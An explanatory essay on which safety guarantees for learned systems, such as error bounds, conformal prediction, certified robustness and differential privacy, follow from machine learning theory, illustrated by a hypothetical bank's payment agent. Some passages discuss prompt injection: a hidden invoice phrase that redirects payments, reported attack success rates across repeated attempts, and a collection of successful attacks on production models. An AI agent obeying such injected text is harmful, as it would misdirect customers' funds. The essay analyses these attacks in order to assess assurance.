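# Which safety properties of learned systems can be proved from machine learning theory alone

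## What a proof about a learned system has to assume

Machine learning theory studies what a program can learn from examples and how well the result holds up on new ones. Some of its theorems bear on safety because they bound how often a model errs on average, how much it reveals about its training records, or how far an input can move before the output changes. Other things people want from a safe system, such as resistance to fraud or careful use by staff, depend on facts about people that no theorem about a model can establish.

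### Models, loss and data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input into an output, such as an email into "spam" or "not spam", or a prompt into text. Training is the procedure that sets the weights from examples. It uses a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The goal is to find weights that make the total loss over the examples small. A learned system is a product whose behaviour comes partly from such a model, together with the software and people around it.

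The average loss on the training examples is easy to compute, but what matters is the average loss on future inputs. To define that at all, the theory needs a source of inputs. In the standard framework, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set it out, there is a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct answers, and every training example is an independent draw from P. This is i.i.d. sampling (independent and identically distributed). The risk of a model f is its expected loss under P:

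R(f) = E[loss of f on a random pair (X, Y) from P]

The training error is the same average over the training examples. A model generalizes well when the two errors are close, even if both are high.

P can be any distribution and is unknown to the learner, but it has to stay fixed over time, and the draws from it have to be independent. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say independence is safe to assume for handwritten digits from many different writers but fails badly in drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the few compounds they pay to test. Since nobody knows P, engineers cannot compute the risk exactly and instead estimate it on a separate test set, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The same textbook raises the question of why data from one distribution should help with predictions under another. A difference between the distribution of inputs in training or testing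 and that of inputs in use is called distribution shift. The standard framework cannot account for such a shift because it assumes that P is fixed.

### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act. The agent reads invoices and customers' instructions and sends one million payments a year. Fraudsters target it, rival banks run similar agents, and staff approve the payments the system flags.

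The bank is invented, but the arrangement is close to current practice. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account through which AI agents can move money under set permissions. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes an agent at the bank BNY that drafts replies to queries about unsettled transfers, with a human manager reviewing each draft. Large American banks are warier of outside agents, which may view customers' accounts but may not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

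### Premises, property, probability

A theorem about a learned model has the form "if these premises hold, the model has this property", often with a probability attached. A guarantee is a proved statement of this kind. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the statistical version as

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

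Here ε limits how often the model errs across the inputs it receives, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false bound. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 5%, the bank can state the bound if it tests its agent on 30,000 payments, drawn independently from the ordinary stream, and finds no errors. An agent with a higher error rate would pass that test less than 5% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues weight each input by its operational profile, the probability that it turns up in use. With a loss of 0 or 1, a misdirected payment of five million dollars then counts for no more than one of five dollars.

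Some guarantees need no data distribution. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which some unknown group of s may be safe. In each round, their procedure samples an output y from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. It abstains after R rounds without an acceptance. They prove that, for every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

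The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of proposing y is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. The acceptance rule divides by that same average, so the chance of proposing and accepting y is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities. For each output, that average is at most the average over any s models picked in advance. Summed over all unsafe outputs, it is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models. Running R rounds multiplies this bound by at most R.

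Suppose the bank ran five models this way, with s = 3 and R = 10. If the three safest each misdirect any given payment with probability one in ten million, the bound is one in a million, or about one payment a year. If the probability is instead one in a thousand, the bound is one in a hundred, or 10,000 payments a year. The theorem holds in both cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models produce unsafe outputs for a prompt, the procedure will too.

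### What the claim ranges over

Evidence that a system errs on at most 1 in 10,000 typical requests may give no support to the separate claim that no one can make it err. At a million payments a year, the first claim allows about a hundred wrong ones. Suppose a certain phrase, hidden in an invoice, always redirects the money. If none of last year's invoices contained the phrase, it had no effect on last year's average, but a fraudster who finds it will put it in every invoice.

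The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states.

A claim about every input in a stated set falls between a claim about average inputs and a claim about an attacker who can choose any input. The main example is certified robustness, a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The proof assumes no input distribution and holds for whichever input in the set an attacker chooses, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

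Before anyone can prove a claim about all attackers, it has to be restated as a claim about a specified family of attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as 1 minus the worst-case risk over a family of admissible attacks. Specifying that family requires a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what they can do and what resources they have.

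How often an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the setting. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's published results from February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reported a success rate of 0% across 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

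If attempts were independent draws with a fixed 17.8% chance of success, eight would give about a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make one almost certain. So the attempts did not fit that model, presumably because they succeeded at once in some scenarios and kept failing in others. Nobody could have calculated the 200-attempt figure from the single-attempt figure.

Later models do better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that result covers only the attacks in the benchmark. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, and notes that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly misses failures before release.

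The widest claim covers every use of a system, and theorems seldom attempt it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They say it does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, adversarial queries, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. For the payments agent, these exclusions include fraudsters, the bank's own software and rival banks.

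### Three kinds of premise

The premises of these results differ in who could show that they hold.

A premise by construction is one that the developer makes true through the algorithm or the software. Examples are noise added during training and a spending limit that the payment software enforces whatever the model outputs. An auditor can confirm such a premise by reading the code and checking that it is the code in use.

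A measured premise is an assumption about data, models or the physical world that someone has to check by measurement. One example is the assumption that the three safest of the bank's five models are safe. The measurement has some error and can go out of date.

A behavioural premise is an assumption about what attackers, competitors, users or operators will do. Evidence for it comes from security research, economics and human factors research. These people may change their behaviour once they learn of the premise.

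A single technical assumption can contain all three, as i.i.d. sampling does at the bank. A random number generator can pick the test payments from last year's log, which makes them a random sample of that log by construction. The bank has to measure whether next year's payments resemble last year's, and it gets the result late. The bank would also be foolish to assume that fraudsters will behave the same way and leave their invoices unchanged once the agent is running.

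Theory alone can prove a property only if every premise holds by construction or can be checked on the algorithm, the data handling or the weights. The consensus theorem meets this condition for the property it states, that the combined risk is at most R times that of the safest s models. The procedure only needs to sample from the models and compute their probabilities, which ordinary language models allow. Theory alone cannot prove that the agent's payments are safe, because that proof also needs s of the models to be safe, and this premise does not meet the condition.

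The result of Bengio and colleagues is harder to classify. Their bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some predictors over others. The second is how much training can enlarge that share. They require that training never use the consequences of deployed predictions as a signal, which a developer can guarantee by construction. They argue, but do not prove, that both factors are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards the coordination. The argument is plausible, but for now only the inequality passes the test. The conclusion that danger is improbable still needs a proof or calculation showing that the factors are small, which may be possible because they are properties of an algorithm.

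A property can pass the test and still be the wrong one to want. *AutoAssumption* (2026) notes that the proof checker Lean compares a proof with the problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what researchers in the field mean. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on verifying that the system works as specified.

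### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in other industries have long had to combine proofs, tests and judgments about people. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, from carmaking to healthcare, later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is an early proposal to use them for the most capable AI systems.

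*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes three parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting them.

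The bank could make the same mistake with a run of 200 failed attacks on its agent. Even if those attacks were independent draws from everything fraudsters will try, the result would only support, at 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about 1.5% of attacks succeed. Fraudsters choose their attacks, so the 200 are not draws of that kind. A theorem can be a step in the argument, but its premises then need their own support.

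The claim may also be narrow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a class of claims that a system is safe only under stated constraints. For the bank, the claim might cover only small payments to accounts the customer has paid before. Even so, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

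### Which of the agent's claims look provable

The bank would like to make at least seven claims about its agent.

| Claim | What it ranges over | Main premises |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above a set limit leaves without staff approval | Every input | The payment software enforces the limit (by construction) |
| The model reveals very little about any one customer's record | Everyone who sees its outputs | Training adds enough noise (by construction) |
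| Small edits to an invoice never change who gets the money | Every input in a stated set | A check on the weights succeeds |
| At most 1 in 10,000 ordinary payments goes wrong | The average input | Random test sample (by construction); next year resembles last year (measured) |
| No fraudster can redirect a payment | Every attacker | What fraudsters know, can do and can afford (behavioural) |
| The agent does not worsen a panic when rival banks' agents react to the same news | Every response by rivals | How rivals set up and run their agents (behavioural) |
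| Staff stop the wrong payments that reach them | Every reviewer and every shift | How people review under load (behavioural) |

The claims about the spending limit, customers' records and small edits look provable, though checking the weights may not be feasible for a system as large as a modern language model. The claim about ordinary payments looks provable for last year's payments, but it is uncertain whether it can be proved for next year's. The last three claims do not look provable from facts about the model.

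Banks already rely on assumptions like this about behaviour, and some are becoming outdated. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two industry leaders told a conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Even the spending limit depends partly on how people behave, because the software can guarantee that somebody pressed "approve" on every large payment but not that they read the request first.

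## Bounds on average error from random samples

The bank's claim that at most 1 in 10,000 ordinary payments goes wrong is a claim about average error, the main subject of statistical learning theory. The bank can support it by testing the agent on payments not used in training, or by deriving a bound from the training examples. Testing is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound when the bank has many checked payments.

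### The held-out test

Suppose the bank freezes the agent, draws n payments at random from the ordinary stream, and has staff check what the agent does with each one. Write R̂ for the share that goes wrong in the test and R for the true rate. The danger is a lucky sample, in which R̂ comes out well below R. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for any t above 0,

P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a given multiple of its mean. Applied to e^(λ(R − R̂)), for any positive number λ, it bounds the chance of a lucky sample by e^(−λt) times the mean of that exponential. Because the payments are independent, the mean is a product of n factors, one per payment. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, which keeps each factor at or below e^(λ²/(8n²)), so the whole bound is e^(−λt + λ²/(8n)). This is smallest at λ = 4nt, where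 it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 30,000 tests, no failures and δ at 5%, the bound is about 0.7%. That allows about 7,000 bad payments in a million, far more than the bank's target of 100.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for losses that vary as much as coin flips, and the results of an agent that seldom fails vary much less. For a test with no failures, a direct calculation does better. An agent with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The bank can rule out every p for which this probability is below δ, which leaves

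R ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 30,000 tests with no errors, the bound is about 0.01%, which is the bank's target. Doubling the number of tests halves this bound, but halving the Hoeffding term takes four times as many tests.

By the exact binomial calculation, one failure during testing raises the number of tests needed for the same claim from 30,000 to about 47,000, and ten failures raise it to about 170,000. Similarly, in *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies in simulation, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

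Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than the bank's test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the zero-failure bound to several of them. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest suite in the comparison, the bound is 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass the 520-prompt suite 59% of the time. These figures assume that the test prompts are drawn independently from the prompts the model will receive in use, which is a generous assumption for a hand-written list.

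The number of trials can also be unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits developers' published results. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs on a single task. One Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranges from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. A reported 0% supports no bound if the number of trials is not given, and it may be a small positive number rounded down.

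The bank draws the sample at random, so that assumption holds by construction, and an auditor can confirm that nobody changed the agent afterwards. How accurately the staff check payments has to be measured. If they overlook half of the wrong payments, a test in which they find no errors supports an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 0.02%.

### From test data to training data

The test bound requires the bank to fix the agent before looking at the test results. If engineers instead try 1,000 versions on the same 30,000 payments and keep the best, that version may look good by luck. To allow for this, they can give each version a thousandth of δ and add up the chances of failure. The Hoeffding term becomes √((ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 60,000), which raises the bound from 0.7% to 1.3%.

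Training is the same problem on a far larger scale, because it picks one setting of the weights out of all possible ones after seeing the examples. An equal split of δ among so many candidates would be useless, so compression bounds split it unevenly:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives every candidate model h its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. Write L(h) for the length of the string.
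2. Give each model the share δ × 2^(−L(h)). For a code of this kind the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the shares add up to at most δ.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share.

The result holds for all the models at once, and therefore for whichever one training picks:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here R̂(h) is the error on the training examples. A shorter description gives a tighter bound because at most 2^L models have descriptions of L bits, and with fewer candidates it is less likely that one fits 30,000 examples by luck. When L is large, there are so many candidates that some will fit almost any set of examples.

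PAC-Bayes bounds generalize the compression bound. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes the form of the guarantee, and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior. The developer fixes a prior distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces a distribution Q. In the standard version, the average error of a model drawn from Q exceeds its average training error by at most √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)). The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If Q is a single model and P gives it probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, and the result is the compression bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

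The formula gives a vacuous bound when applied directly to a language model. A model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to describe. With 30,000 examples, the penalty exceeds 1,000, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1. For the penalty to fall below 1 with the same number of examples, the description would have to fit in about 11 kilobytes.

For a long time, most bounds for neural networks were vacuous. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a 1971 measure of how many patterns a class of models can fit, grow with the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a small network with random weights in 2017. Lotfi and colleagues computed non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2024, but only after compressing the models. Both results cover altered models rather than the ones people wanted to use.

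Two recent approaches bound a model's error without modifying the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) divides the space of inputs into regions and uses the number of examples in each. For a large image classifier with a validation error of 20%, the paper's bound is 30%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a simpler stand-in model and adds the rate at which the two models disagree, since the original can be wrong only when the stand-in is wrong or the two differ. For a digit classifier with a test error of 0.5%, the paper's best bound is 1.8%, against 87% for the region method and about 300 million percent for an older bound based on the size of the weights. On a harder set of photographs, the best bound is 17% for a test error of 6%. In both cases, the best bound came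 from training the stand-in on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, which was held out.

### What the 2026 bounds certify

The newest results for language models shorten the description by encoding only the update to the original model. The original weights can be left out because they were fixed before the new training began.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to judges, models that read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is safe. The paper adapts five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to each of four sets of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. Its most compact method trains a few numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits, and stores one scale for all the layers. The smallest update to one 8-billion-weight judge takes 80 bits for its weights and scale.

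With 80 bits and 792 examples, the formula above adds 19 percentage points to the training error. On the smallest dataset, the certified error rates were 36% to 40%, for judges whose test error was 14% to 20%. On the largest, they were 17% to 23%, within about two points of the test error. Standard adaptors, whose descriptions took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, had vacuous bounds on every dataset. Compression raised the judges' error rate on the largest dataset by 2 to 7 points compared with the standard ones.

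Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with ordinary held-out bounds. The held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets, and 1% was enough on a set of 29,000 examples. Their method is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce. It would be a poor choice for the bank, which has millions of payments. Even if an agent with an 80-bit update made no errors on 30,000 training payments, the zero-failure version of the compression bound would be about 0.2%, or twenty times the held-out figure.

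Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems and code with unit tests. The model samples its answers at random, so a bound must account for this randomness as well as that of the prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) rewrites the sampling so that all its randomness comes from noise that does not depend on the weights. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, and Hoeffding's inequality applies once to the prompts and once to the noise.

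They trained a 4-billion-weight model in four domains, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks in each. They used a large update as a teacher for a small one, then rounded the small update to five levels and compressed it to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The small update kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the model with the small update, and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. This is good evidence that the model learned something that applies beyond the training tasks, but it falls far short of a bound on rare failures.

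*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model through its training instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training data from a shared random seed, and a teacher selects which candidates the student trains on. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the student and teacher agree. The code's length doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, and larger models turned out to need fewer bits to reach the same loss.

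They computed code lengths for models of up to a billion weights. With 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. (A nat is a unit of information, and guessing at random among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56.) The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. Producing the code could take impossibly long, but the bound requires only that the code exist. The bound covers only how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't rule out errors such as sending money to the wrong account.

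The premises of these bounds mostly hold by construction. An auditor can recompute the code length and the training error, and can check that the developers fixed the code in advance. It is harder for outsiders to check that the original model had not already seen the examples, which for public datasets requires access to the original training data. The bounds also assume i.i.d. sampling. Lamb and colleagues note that any change to the system prompt, the prompts or the model under judgment requires a new certificate.

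### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, bounds error by letting a model give several answers. The bank's agent could return a short list of possible accounts and pass the payment to staff if it lists more than one.

To set this up, the bank takes 999 payments that played no part in training and whose correct accounts it knows. It gives each payment a score, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct account. It sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as a threshold. For a new payment, it scores each possible account in the same way and lists those at or below the threshold. If the new payment comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct account is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list therefore has at least a 99% chance of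 containing the correct account, because it does so whenever that score is among the first 990.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, though a bad model produces long lists. The payments need not be independent, as long as every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. But the 99% is an average over all payments. If 1% of payments go to new suppliers, the list can miss the correct account for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The bank can calibrate new suppliers separately if it has enough examples, but it cannot do this for every possible invoice. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for inputs that vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input under every distribution without giving uselessly large sets.

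### When next year's payments differ

All these bounds apply to payments from the same source as the sample. How much that condition matters depends on what the bank wants to conclude.

Random sampling alone cannot guarantee that training will work. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in which the learner sees fewer than half of the possible inputs. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution that some rule labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a 1-in-7 chance of producing a model that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. This is because, if every labelling of the inputs is possible, the sample gives no information about the unseen ones, and any algorithm gets half of them wrong on average over all the labellings.

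This is consistent with the earlier bounds. A held-out test would reveal the bad model, and a compression bound would be loose because no short description fits a random labelling. The theorem shows that conclusions about unseen cases need an assumption linking them to seen ones. For the bank, that assumption has to link last year's payments to next year's.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), worked out what such a link has to contain. Take yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a payment to a certain account is correct. Let S be the source of last year's payments, T the source of next year's, and H the class of models under consideration. Leaving out sampling error, they prove that

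R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models in H can differ between S and T. In principle, the bank can estimate it from next year's invoices without knowing the correct answers. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any one model in H has on S and T. It is small only if one model can do well in both years, and measuring it requires correct answers from T.

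Suppose a supplier changes its bank account, but its invoices look the same and nothing else about the stream changes. The distance is zero, but payments to the old account have gone from correct to wrong, so the whole change is in λ. Once the bank has enough checked payments to estimate λ, it could test the agent on them instead. Zhu and colleagues do this for models that they move between domains. Given labelled tasks from the new domain, the penalty for description length disappears and an ordinary held-out bound remains. Some guarantees don't assume a fixed source, but they bound the learner's regret instead.

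Many fast learning algorithms have proofs that hold only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. A newer line of work adds a test of this assumption. In *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2023), Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair the learner with a tester that examines the data and accepts or declines. If it accepts, the model's error is, with high probability, close to the lowest in its class, whatever the true distribution. If the inputs really are Gaussian, the tester must accept with high probability, so it can't just decline every time.

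No finite sample can prove that a distribution is Gaussian, so the tester checks only the properties of the distribution that the learner's proof uses. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2023) showed that for many classes of models, checking low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates, is enough. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) extends the idea to data whose distribution may change. Its learner gets labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new, and it must accept when the two sets of inputs have the same distribution.

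This is the most direct way theory has found to turn a measured premise into one an algorithm checks, but it has limits that matter to the bank. The proofs cover only simple rules, such as a linear threshold or a small decision tree, over inputs with a convenient distribution. The samples must still be independent draws. The bank also cannot tell from unlabelled invoices that a supplier has changed its account. The guarantee under shift therefore requires one rule to fit both sources, which is what λ measures in the Ben-David bound.

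### Failures too rare to test for

Even if the stream of payments is perfectly stable, the 3/n rule requires 3 million tests without a failure, or three years of the bank's payments, to show that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Showing a rate of at most one in a billion would take 3,000 years of payments. Computers can run the agent much faster than payments arrive, but made-up invoices come from a different source than real ones, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. The bank could test more of the difficult invoices and reweight the results, but this works only for kinds of difficulty it has thought of and whose frequency it knows.

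Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, where the usual limit on catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. By the same rule, showing at 95% confidence that software meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem.

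Butler and Finelli also considered combining several less reliable programs as a way around this. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and fail independently, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. About 300,000 failure-free tests of each program would support the individual rates. But this calculation also assumes independence, and checking that assumption at this level means looking for joint failures that should occur once in 10 billion runs. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot do this, and that programs written by separate teams had failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rates of several AI models, especially if they learned from similar data.

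*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning. If a system has run for a time t without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that it survives a further time s is t / (t + s). After one year without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is 50%. For that chance to reach 99.9%, the system would need to have already run for 999 years without a failure.

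A different starting belief changes these numbers, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that, at such extremes, most of the confidence must come from that belief. It could rest on a proof, a very simple design or a long record with similar systems. For the bank's agent, the spending limit is the best candidate for this kind of support because it is simple enough to prove correct.

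## Guarantees that hold against any adversary or environment

Differential privacy guarantees and regret bounds are the strongest candidates for safety properties that theory alone can prove. Unlike bounds on average error, they don't depend on a link between the payments the bank has tested and the payments still to come. A differential privacy guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows, and a regret bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent picks to do the most damage.

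### Differential privacy

Suppose the bank wants to publish how many of its customers fell for a certain fraud. An exact count can reveal whether a particular customer did, because an attacker who knows the answer for everyone else can work out the last one by subtraction. Removing names from detailed records often fails to protect privacy too. *Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) cites the example of Netflix, which released film ratings without names. Two researchers identified some of the subscribers by matching those ratings with public ones on another site.

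Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much any one record can change the distribution of a randomized algorithm's output. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in a single record. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

The bank can achieve this with the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise v to the count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|v|). If the true count is c under D and c′ under D′, the density of publishing a number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|) under D and e^(−ε|y − c′|) under D′. The ratio of the two is e^(ε(|y − c′| − |y − c|)). One record changes the count by at most 1, so the ratio is at most e^ε for every y. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 customers on average,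 which matters for a count of 20 but not for a count of 20,000.

The proof of differential privacy makes no assumption about the attacker. An attacker who knows every other record still faces almost the same distribution of outputs, whatever the last record contains. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) point out in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* that unlimited computing power doesn't help either.

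By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies an attacker's odds that the bank used a certain record by at most e^ε, which is 7.4 at ε = 2. An attacker who starts out 50% sure has odds of 1 to 1, which can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 7%.

Further processing of the output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the data again. For any function f, the event that f(M(D)) falls in a set T is the same as the event that M(D) is one of the outputs that f maps to T, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. If the output is the weights of a language model, everything the model later writes is post-processing. An attacker can try a billion prompts or analyze the weights, and the bound on what they learn about a training record stays the same, which no amount of red-teaming could establish.

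The bound covers only what the model learned in training. If the payments agent looks up a customer's file while handling an invoice and copies it into a reply, private training does not prevent the leak. It also does not limit how the agent responds to an edited invoice, which certified robustness addresses.

The ε values of separate releases add up, so k releases at ε each give a total of kε. The same is true for groups of records, because a database can be turned into one that differs in k records by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). For five records at ε = 2, the effective ε is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. A 50% belief that the bank used all five records, rather than none of them, could rise to 99.995%.

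*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that multiplying ε by k overstates the average effect of including a text k times in training. At ε = 2, including a text once can raise the model's expected score by at most 0.76, for any score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the model reproduces the text. For five copies, using ε = 5 × 2 = 10 gives a limit of 0.9999 and the paper's exact formula gives about 0.996, so both limits allow almost complete memorization.

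### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe the training, which used the same 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as Google's earlier Gemma 2. The method, DP-SGD, repeats four steps:

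1. Pick a random batch of text sequences, giving each sequence the same small chance of selection.
2. For each sequence separately, compute the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that sequence.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the weights.

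Clipping limits the effect of one sequence on the sum, just as one customer can change a count by at most 1. Choosing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss further, because any one sequence is absent from most batches. Accounting software adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch.

The resulting guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Because the noise is Gaussian, the guarantee uses a slightly weaker definition that adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This permits rare outputs that reveal more than ε allows, but here δ is at most about one in nine billion.

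VaultGemma's guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a passage included seven times, the group argument weakens the guarantee to ε = 14. Hsu and colleagues describe an algorithm that satisfies ε = 14 and yet, if a targeted person is in the database, has a 99% probability of publishing that person's record out of a million possible records. So the theorem does not rule out VaultGemma reciting a passage included seven times. Google sampled documents from most of its sources fewer than three times. Two copies give an ε of 4, which still allows a 50% belief that the passage was in the training data to rise to 98%.

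Google tested whether the model reproduces its training data by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. Google found no memorization, even counting near matches, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

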